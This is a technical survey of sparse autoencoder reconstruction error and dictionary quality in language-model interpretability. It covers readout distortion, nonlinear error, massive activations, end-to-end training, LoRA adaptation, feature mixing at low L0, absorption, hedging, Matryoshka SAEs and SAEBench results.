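$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

The gradient g gives the slope of the loss in each direction of the activation, and the matrix H gives its curvature. Squared error would correctly rank reconstructions by how much they raise the loss only if the gradient term averaged out over tokens and the curvature were the same in every direction, and training an SAE to minimise squared error enforces neither condition.

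### Equal error, different readouts

A readout is a linear function of the activation that someone fits to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that L0 and squared error do not determine which readouts survive reconstruction. The proof uses ridge regression, which chooses the readout's weights u to minimise

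$$\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert Xu - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert u \rVert_2^2$$

Here X holds n activations, one per row, y holds the n values to predict, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Deshpande measures readout distortion by fitting one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and taking the squared distance between their predictions.

Two dimensions are enough for the proof. Take two inputs with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), a dictionary with one direction along each axis, and λ = 0.5. Codes A and B each use one latent per input, and each makes one activation too long by 0.5:

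| | Copy of (1, 0) | Copy of (0, 1) | Squared error | Distortion when y = (1, 0) | Distortion when y = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Code B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.037 |

When y = (1, 0), the readout should give 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. A readout fitted to the original activations gives 0.5 for the first input, because the penalty keeps its weight small. A readout fitted to code B's copies also gives 0.5, but one fitted to code A's copies gives 0.69, a squared difference of 0.037 from the original readout. When y = (0, 1), the results for the two codes are reversed. The same pattern holds for any positive λ, because a readout of this kind predicts t²/(t² + 2λ) for an activation of length t. This value rises with t, so lengthening one copy always changes the readout that depends on it.

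The codes have the same L0, squared error and average distortion, so which one is better depends on which property someone wants to read from them.

Squared error also gives too much weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. If σ² is the sum of the squared activations along some direction, dropping that direction adds σ² to the squared error. It adds only (σ²/(σ² + nλ))², which never exceeds 1, to the distortion averaged over all targets. With nλ = 1, dropping a direction with σ² = 100 adds 100 times as much squared error as dropping one with σ² = 1, but only about four times as much distortion (0.98 against 0.25). Dropping the larger direction is still worse by both measures. Dropping the smaller one adds more distortion only if some targets matter more than others, for example if the targets that depend on the smaller direction count five times as much.

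Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and an average k of 32. The SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and training data, but one was trained with a distortion term added to the usual loss. On new text, that SAE had 10.6% to 11.4% less readout distortion and very slightly lower squared error. It preserved 67% to 69% of random targets clearly better than the other SAE did, and 9% to 10% clearly worse.

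A refitted readout can adapt to a changed activation, but the model's own later layers have fixed weights. If an SAE rotated every activation by 90 degrees, readout distortion would be zero, because the refitted readout would rotate too, but the model would fail. For this reason Deshpande kept squared error in the loss and tested the spliced model separately, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities P and the spliced ones Q:

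$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. On ordinary web text, the SAEs with the distortion term had a KL divergence 1% to 2.6% lower than the ordinary SAEs they were paired with. They did worse than the ordinary SAEs on indirect object identification, a standard task in circuit research. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 alone got 99.7% of these prompts right, but it scored 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the distortion-term SAEs spliced in than with the ordinary ones.

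The latents did not become better detectors of known concepts either. Deshpande fitted probes limited to five latents each on 60 families of concepts, using one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160m. The probes' average AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.004 lower with the distortion term. These experiments cover only a few SAEs on small models, but they show that preserving refitted readouts, preserving the model's behaviour and concentrating a concept in a few latents are separate achievements.

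### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector itself, using 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

$$e = Bx + e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

An SAE that simply lacks some directions produces linear error. For example, if it has no latent for the third axis, its error is (0, 0, x₃), and a matrix that copies the third entry predicts it perfectly. If the error depends on which features are active together, no single matrix can predict it, so it is part of the nonlinear error.

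The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Errors also fell on the same tokens at every dictionary size, so multiplying a small SAE's errors by a constant gave a good estimate of the errors of a much larger SAE.

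Enlarging the dictionary mainly reduced the linear part of the error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues' fitted curve gives an unexplained variance of 31% with 16,000 latents and 22% with a million. The nonlinear part stayed at about 12% at every size. If the trend continues, an unlimited dictionary would still leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained, about two thirds of it nonlinear. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear part. Nonlinear error may therefore help explain the irreducible term in Gao and colleagues' formula, which also stayed constant as dictionaries grew and fell as k rose.

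The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn than the linear part does. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the SAE for the nonlinear error reconstructed its input less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. Searching for a better code for each input, instead of using the encoder's, reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly, so the amortisation gap is probably not its main source. Predicting the nonlinear error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more.

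Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error affects the model by splicing in the reconstruction with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back. Each part accounted for a share of the added loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error, which larger dictionaries fail to remove, affects the model about as much for its size as the linear error that they do remove.

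### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Gurnee (2024) compared replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction to adding a random vector of the same length as the SAE's error. The reconstruction raised the loss more, and Gurnee called SAE errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), and Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), replaced the random vector with one that points along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that SAE errors no longer looked unusual in this comparison.

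The choice of baseline matters because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a model's activations have 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 in 20 of them and 0.1 in the rest. A random vector has on average 2.6% (20/768) of its squared length in those 20 dimensions, while the difference between two activations has more than 99% there. If later layers depend mostly on those 20 dimensions, adding the random vector perturbs the model very little for its length.

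The two findings are compatible. Gurnee's comparison shows that SAE error cannot be treated as harmless noise of the same size, but it does not show that SAEs fail in an unusually damaging way. An SAE that misses a feature makes an error along a direction the model uses, and the difference between two activations also lies along such directions. That difference is therefore the fairer baseline for judging whether SAE errors are pathological. It is a low standard, though, because moving an activation towards that of an unrelated token can do plenty of damage.

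### The size of the cost

Gao and colleagues estimated that splicing their SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. A modest rise in loss can correspond to such a large cut in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, cutting compute by a factor of ten would raise loss by only 12%. The estimate is for one SAE on a model from 2023 and should not be applied to current SAEs.

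Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give more recent figures for nine open models. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of each model, with k = 64 and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 8% to 21%. These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones may raise the loss less.

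Part of this degradation comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens, often the first. Early layers produce them, and attention heads direct surplus attention to those tokens. Because the values are so large, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for between 69% and 99.9% of the variance in the nine models' activations.

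An SAE can therefore score very well by getting PC1 right. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, the unexplained variance (FVU) is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.89% of the variance (w₁ = 0.9989). The SAE reconstructs this component almost perfectly but leaves 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Those directions hold only 0.11% of the total variance. The unexplained share of the total is therefore about 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.0004, so the SAE appears to explain 99.96% of the variance.

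Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations, trained a new SAE on what remained, and added PC1 back to the SAE's output before splicing. They call this a bypass. The table shows the bypass's effect on the rise in loss.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Rise in loss, standard SAE (nats) | Rise in loss, with bypass (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
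| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

The bypass helps because it frees latents for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2's SAE used about 3 and Pythia's about 1, but Qwen's still used 27, which probably explains why Qwen gained so much more than the others. In Llama, the massive activations occur almost only at the first position, so the bypass could help on few tokens.

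The bypass SAEs had a slight advantage because they used 64 latents plus a separate number for PC1. When Delisle and Tan reduced k to 63 to compensate, the SAE for Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstruction outside PC1, and those for the three other models they tested kept 68% to 80%. The bypass leaves the language model unchanged and copies PC1 exactly, but the sparse code doesn't represent PC1. This omission matters little if PC1 mostly serves to steer attention, but it matters more to anyone who wants to explain how the model does that.

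Massive activations also distort a common way of finding important latents, which is to delete each one from the reconstruction and measure the rise in loss. With TopK, several latents can jointly reconstruct the component along PC1, as long as their other components cancel. Suppose the PC1 component has a size of 10 and two latents each point 60 degrees away from PC1, on opposite sides. If both have a value of 10, their sum is exactly right. Deleting either one leaves a squared error of 100, three quarters of it perpendicular to PC1, and deleting both leaves the same total error.

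Such latents differ between training runs, even though they look very important. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents whose deletion did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained from another random start. With the bypass, most of the top 50 had a match. The bypass rankings were also more useful for changing behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five top-ranked latents between sentences with singular and plural subjects. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking, but it worked 37.5% of the time with the bypass ranking.

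### Training the SAE on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained directly to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. Each training step replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and computes the KL divergence from the original output. The gradient passes back through those frozen layers to the SAE. Reconstruction errors that don't affect the output don't increase the KL divergence, so the SAE can use its latents for directions that do affect it.

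*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) compares an ordinary TopK SAE with an end-to-end one trained on KL divergence alone, both at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with k = 64. The unmodified model had a loss of 2.476. The ordinary SAE reached a spliced loss of 2.60 after 59 hours of training but never reached 2.59. The end-to-end SAE reached 2.60 after 37 hours and 2.57 after 243, so it raised the loss by about a quarter less than the ordinary SAE did. Each step of end-to-end training is slow because it needs a forward and backward pass through the language model, whereas an ordinary SAE can train on stored activations.

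An end-to-end SAE leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its reconstruction may no longer resemble the activation it replaces. Suppose a later layer uses only the sum of two activation entries. Replacing (3, 1) with (0, 4) leaves the output unchanged, although the code represents a state the model was never in. Braun and colleagues themselves raised the concern that such reconstructions could cause the model to compute the same output in a different way. Low KL divergence is good evidence that the code keeps the information needed to produce the output, but weaker evidence that the latents match what the model represents at that layer.

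Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, proposed a compromise that takes less compute than full end-to-end training. The SAE is trained on reconstruction first, then fine-tuned briefly on KL divergence and squared error together. According to Deshpande, this recovers much of the benefit of end-to-end training. The resulting SAE is also more likely to describe the original model, because the squared error term penalises reconstructions that drift from the real activation.

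### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and adjusted the language model to suit a finished SAE. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices A and B:

$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + ABx$$

If W₀ is a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix and the rank (the width of A) is 64, the update has about 295,000 trainable parameters, compared with 5.3 million in W₀. Training adjusts only A and B to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output of the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

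On public SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss, with the largest percentage for the sparsest codes. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers, which suggests that much of the damage is easy to correct in the next layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the adapted model reached a spliced loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, about 20 times faster than the end-to-end SAE. Adaptation was also faster on Llama-3.2-1B, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss.

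Adaptation helped more with several SAEs at once, because each SAE receives activations that the previous ones have already distorted. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. Circuit studies usually avoid this build-up by adding each SAE's error back as a separate term.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research usually studies a frozen model, whereas their method changes the model. How much this matters depends on which layers they adapted. For the public Gemma SAEs, they adapted only the layers after the SAE, so the SAE encodes the same activations into the same code as before, and its latents describe those activations no better or worse. But the later layers respond differently to the latents, so an experiment that deletes a latent and observes the output tests the adapted model. For their own TopK SAEs, they adapted earlier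 layers too, so the activations also change.

The adapted models stayed close to the originals in some respects. Adaptation brought activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original model's. With the SAE removed, adaptation changed the score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 49.3% to 50.0% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and from 70.0% to 68.8% for the 9-billion-parameter version. With the SAE in place, adaptation lowered the mean loss but raised the loss on 37% of tokens.

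### A spliced loss below the original

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an SAE whose spliced-in reconstruction lowers the loss below that of the original model, whereas the repairs described so far try to bring the spliced loss down towards the original. With k = 64 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, splicing in the reconstruction reduced the loss by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. The loss also fell on three other models, by between 0.12 nats on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.15 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

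ScopeSAE chooses a different layer for each token. For every candidate layer l, it multiplies the activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the next token:

$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l} \log p(x_{t+1}) \cdot h_l$$

A high score means that setting that layer's activation to zero would, to a first approximation, make the next token much less likely. Zeng and colleagues put the scores on a common scale, choose the layer with the highest score, and train a single TopK SAE on the activations selected this way. When they splice in the SAE, they replace the activation only at the chosen layer.

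This procedure uses the correct next token to decide where to splice, which could leak the right answer. Zeng and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the experiment with the model's own most likely token in place of the correct one, and the loss still fell by 0.21 nats. The model must still finish a complete pass before the layer is chosen, so the choice carries some information about its final prediction back to a middle layer. That information alone does not produce the effect, because applying the same rule to SAEs trained separately on each layer raised the loss by 0.08 nats.

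Zeng and colleagues argue that the SAE removes parts of the activation that interfere with the prediction. They split the reconstruction error into a part parallel to the loss gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part back lowered the loss by a further 0.11 nats, while adding the perpendicular part back raised it by 0.33. To first order, a change perpendicular to the gradient doesn't affect the loss, so the 0.33-nat increase means that these errors are too large for that approximation, which limits the use of gradients to judge harm.

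A lower loss does not make ScopeSAE a more faithful description of the model. If the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and the spliced one gives it 0.6, the loss falls by 0.18 nats because the two models disagree. In the reported results, the loss fell by 0.44 nats on tokens where the original model's top prediction was correct and rose by 0.14 nats on the others, so splicing mainly made the model more confident in its existing predictions. A loss recovered above 100%, which ScopeSAE also achieves, therefore indicates that splicing changed the model.

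ScopeSAE also had a higher KL divergence from the original output than the ordinary TopK SAE (495 against 109 on the same scale) and a higher normalised squared error (0.24 against 0.13). When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to reduce the KL divergence, it fell to 98, but the loss with the SAE spliced in rose from 0.20 nats below the original model's to 0.07 above it. They take this as evidence that their choice of layers causes the improvement in loss. A simpler reading is that the improvement came from departures from the original model, which the fine-tuning removed.

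The unmodified model may also have had unusual room for improvement. Its loss in this test works out to about 3.98 nats, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 2.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. Zeng and colleagues used different text and the instruction-tuned version, which may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts a text poorly is easier to improve by accident.

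## How the sparsity limit changes which features are learned

A tight limit on active latents changes the dictionary as well as dropping features from the reconstruction. When an activation contains more features than the limit allows latents, the SAE can lower its error by learning directions that mix several features. Those latents then misrepresent their features even on inputs with few enough features to fit within the limit.

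### When the wrong dictionary has the lower error

In a simple example, two features lie along perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂. Both are active with size 1 half the time, only f₁ is active a quarter of the time, and only f₂ is active a quarter of the time. An SAE has two latents, no biases and k = 1. The table gives the squared error for the true dictionary and for one that replaces f₂ with the normalised sum of both features.

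| Active features | Share of inputs | Error with f₁ and f₂ | Error with f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ only | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The true dictionary omits one feature whenever both features are active. The mixed dictionary reconstructs the pair exactly and makes an error only when f₂ occurs alone, so training on squared error leads to the mixed dictionary. Tilting the mixed direction about 7 degrees towards f₂ lowers the average error slightly further, to 0.11. With k = 2, the true dictionary is better because it has no error, while the mixed one still cannot reconstruct f₂ when it occurs alone.

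The mixed latent's direction contains as much of f₁ as of f₂, so deleting or amplifying it would change both features. Someone looking only at the inputs that activate it would mislabel it "f₂", because it is active exactly when f₂ is present.

### Toy models with a known answer

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether training produces such dictionaries. They made artificial activations by adding up known features, so they knew every feature's direction and the average number active at once, which they call the true L0. Most of their SAEs used BatchTopK, which allows fractional L0.

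Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's small model had five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average (a true L0 of 2). One feature, f₀, tended to occur with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of f₀ but no component of one another. A bad starting point cannot explain this result, because training began at the correct dictionary.

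When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made f₀ less likely to occur with the other features, the four latents gained a negative component of f₀ instead. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell further below 2, and it disappeared when the correlation was zero. Negative mixing could affect many latents in a language model, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

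The larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, a random pattern of correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected. On 100,000 samples, this SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, which was 44% lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the correct features and held to the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained latents hardly resembled the true features, but the trained SAE still had a lower error than the one built from the correct features.

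At every L0 below 11, the correct SAE had a higher reconstruction error than the trained one, so the usual comparison of trade-off curves in that range would lead a researcher to reject the training method that found the true features. This problem disappears once L0 reaches the true value, where the trained SAE and the correct one coincide.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the limit is too tight. They tilt the direction of latent i slightly towards another feature j:

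$$d_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Consider the inputs on which latent i is active and feature j is present but latent j misses the top k. If the two features have sizes mᵢ and mⱼ, the squared error in these two directions is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

At ε = 0, the error on the first group of inputs falls with slope −2mᵢmⱼ. On all other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε² or none. With mᵢ = mⱼ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls by 0.20 on the first group and rises by at most 0.02 on the rest. However rare the first group is, a small enough tilt lowers the average error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary.

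This requires only that some inputs have more than k active features. With plain TopK, it can happen even when k equals the true average number of active features per input. BatchTopK avoids this problem in the toy models because it can vary the number of active latents between inputs.

The proof assumes perpendicular features, an encoder and decoder with the same weights, and no biases. Under these assumptions, a positive tilt helps for any two features that meet the condition, whether or not they are correlated. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The lack of biases in the proof probably explains the difference. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a dropped feature, so mixing helps only by correcting for departures from that average, which depend on correlation. The theorem therefore shows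 that there is a pressure to mix, but the experiments are a better guide to its size and sign.

Too high an L0 also damages the dictionary. At an L0 of 18, the SAE in the 50-feature model learned some mixed latents, though many others stayed correct. This is probably because many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well when the SAE can use more latents than it needs. In two dimensions with k = 2, for example, the directions (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) can reproduce any non-negative combination of the two features exactly, so their reconstruction loss is the same as that of the true directions.

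The damage from too low an L0 is harder to undo than the damage from too high an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, and it ended with the correct features. In another, L0 rose from 2 to 11, and many latents were still wrong at the end.

### Looking for the right L0 in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a measure that does not depend on them. They chose the average absolute cosine between all pairs of the h decoder directions:

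$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If many latents contain a component of the same common feature, they point slightly towards or away from one another. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each contain a 0.3 component of a third feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the 50-feature model, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the 50 features were squeezed into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve.

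They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0, and scored each SAE on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. For layer 7 of Llama, decoder similarity had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, then fell sharply and stayed nearly flat over a wide range. In both cases, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where decoder similarity starts to rise as L0 falls. For layer 12 of Gemma, the estimated best L0 was 200 to 250. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 have a value below 100.

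Because the Gemma minimum is broad, the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at choosing a precise value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and recommend using it alongside probing where labelled data exist. The measure may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where such data are scarce.

A language model may not have a true L0 at all. The argument relies on each activation being a sum of separate linear features that are either present or absent. If many features fade gradually towards zero, their number depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. The best L0 also depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, decoder similarity was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of the features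 that had no latent of their own.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. On layer 12 of Gemma, most projections of activations onto the decoder directions were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, a sign of less mixing, but at 750 a large group of projections was strong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. These results are stronger evidence that a very low L0 corrupts the dictionary than that any particular L0 is correct.

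### Absorption

Some incorrect dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly with fewer active latents than the correct one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that this happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so the correct dictionary represents it with two latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". The SAE can use only one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and switching off the "starts with S" latent for that word. They call this feature absorption.

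The proof uses a general feature f₁ and a specific feature f₂ that occurs only when f₁ does. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The first latent has the direction f₁ and the second has the direction f₂ + δf₁.

1. If only f₁ is present, the first latent is 1 and the second is 0, so the reconstruction is exact.
2. If both are present, the first latent is 1 − δ and the second is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ.
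3. The L1 penalty on inputs with both features is proportional to (1 − δ) + 1, or 2 − δ. It is lowest at δ = 1, when the general latent is silent.

The second direction in this proof grows longer as δ increases, but SAEs usually keep directions at length one. With that restriction, the second latent has to equal √(1 + δ²). Absorption still lowers the penalty, but the sum falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for TopK in *C2R*, where full absorption uses one active latent instead of two and frees the other to reduce error elsewhere.

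Chanin and colleagues documented a case in a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S and was active on most of them, but not on "short". A second latent, for variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's was, but its value on this word was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting the second latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, deleting it had no significant effect.

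Someone who inspected only the inputs that activate the general latent would not notice the exception. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common at low L0 and in larger dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent is responsible. In toy models where the general feature varied in size, the general latent often stayed on at a fraction of its proper value.

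L0 also affected the kind of errors first-letter latents made. At low L0, they were usually active only on the correct words but missed many of them, while at high L0 they missed fewer but were also active on wrong words. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, although it varied by letter.

### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. When the dictionary is too small for both latents, the latent for one feature takes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this distortion hedging.

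Suppose an SAE has a single latent. Feature f₁ occurs alone on 30% of inputs, f₁ and f₂ occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. A latent that points exactly along f₁ leaves a squared error of 1 whenever f₂ is present, for an average of 0.1. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards f₂ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when f₁ is alone but much better when both are present, which lowers the average to 0.07. The tilt helps because squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones.

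A stronger sparsity penalty does not help in this case, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. It can help when f₂ sometimes occurs without f₁, because the tilted latent then becomes active on extra inputs, which the penalty discourages. For features that tend not to occur together, the latent gains a negative component, and the penalty again has no effect.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had absorbed parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features have their own latents. In one case, a new latent represented CSS scripts in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages use mainly to link to such scripts. Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging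 fell steeply as the number of latents grew, but never to zero.

A very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but dictionary size had a much larger effect. This seems to conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*, which attributes severe mixing to low L0, but the hedging test may not detect that kind of mixing. The test adds latents and checks whether the old directions change. The extra latents relieve a shortage in the dictionary, but BatchTopK keeps the number of active latents the same, so the reason to mix features remains and the old directions need not change.

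A larger dictionary has less hedging but more absorption, so changing the dictionary size cannot remove both distortions.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, take a different approach, which builds several dictionary sizes into one SAE. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary, like nested Russian dolls. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors at every size:

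$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" comes later. If the "starts with S" latent switched off on "short", the smallest group would lose the first-letter information and its error would rise. This higher error penalizes switching the latent off.

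A Matryoshka SAE's full reconstruction is less accurate than an ordinary SAE's at the same L0. It uses two latents to describe "short" where an ordinary SAE uses one, which leaves fewer for everything else. Its early latents must also serve several reconstructions, so their directions are not the best ones for the full dictionary alone. Some of ordinary SAEs' advantage on the trade-off curve therefore comes from absorption.

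The small groups act as small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that, in the encoder, absorption makes the general latent respond negatively to a specific feature, while hedging makes it respond positively. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, they multiplied the loss for the smallest group by 0.25, and the two effects almost cancelled. On Gemma-2-2b, they gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved sparse probing compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, and kept absorption low. However, no single weight can balance the two effects for every feature, because the right weight depends on how often the features occur together.

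Nesting also does not guarantee that SAEs from different training runs, or with different sparsity levels, will use the same features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### How benchmark scores change with L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for SAEBench, using seven methods, dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0s from 20 to 1,000. No single L0 was best on all their tests.

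| Test | What a good score means | L0 that tends to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well with the SAE spliced in | High |
| Automated interpretability | A written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it | Low |
| Absorption | A general latent has few unexplained exceptions | High |
| Sparse probing | One or a few latents are enough to detect a concept | Moderate |
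| RAVEL | Changing latents alters one fact about a thing but not related facts | High, often above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deleting the latents for one category harms detection of that category only | High, often above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue | Moderate |

In RAVEL, for example, researchers transfer some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With a good SAE, they can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that low L0 harms such tests because it forces several concepts into each active latent, which fits the toy results on mixing. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, somewhat below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for probing.

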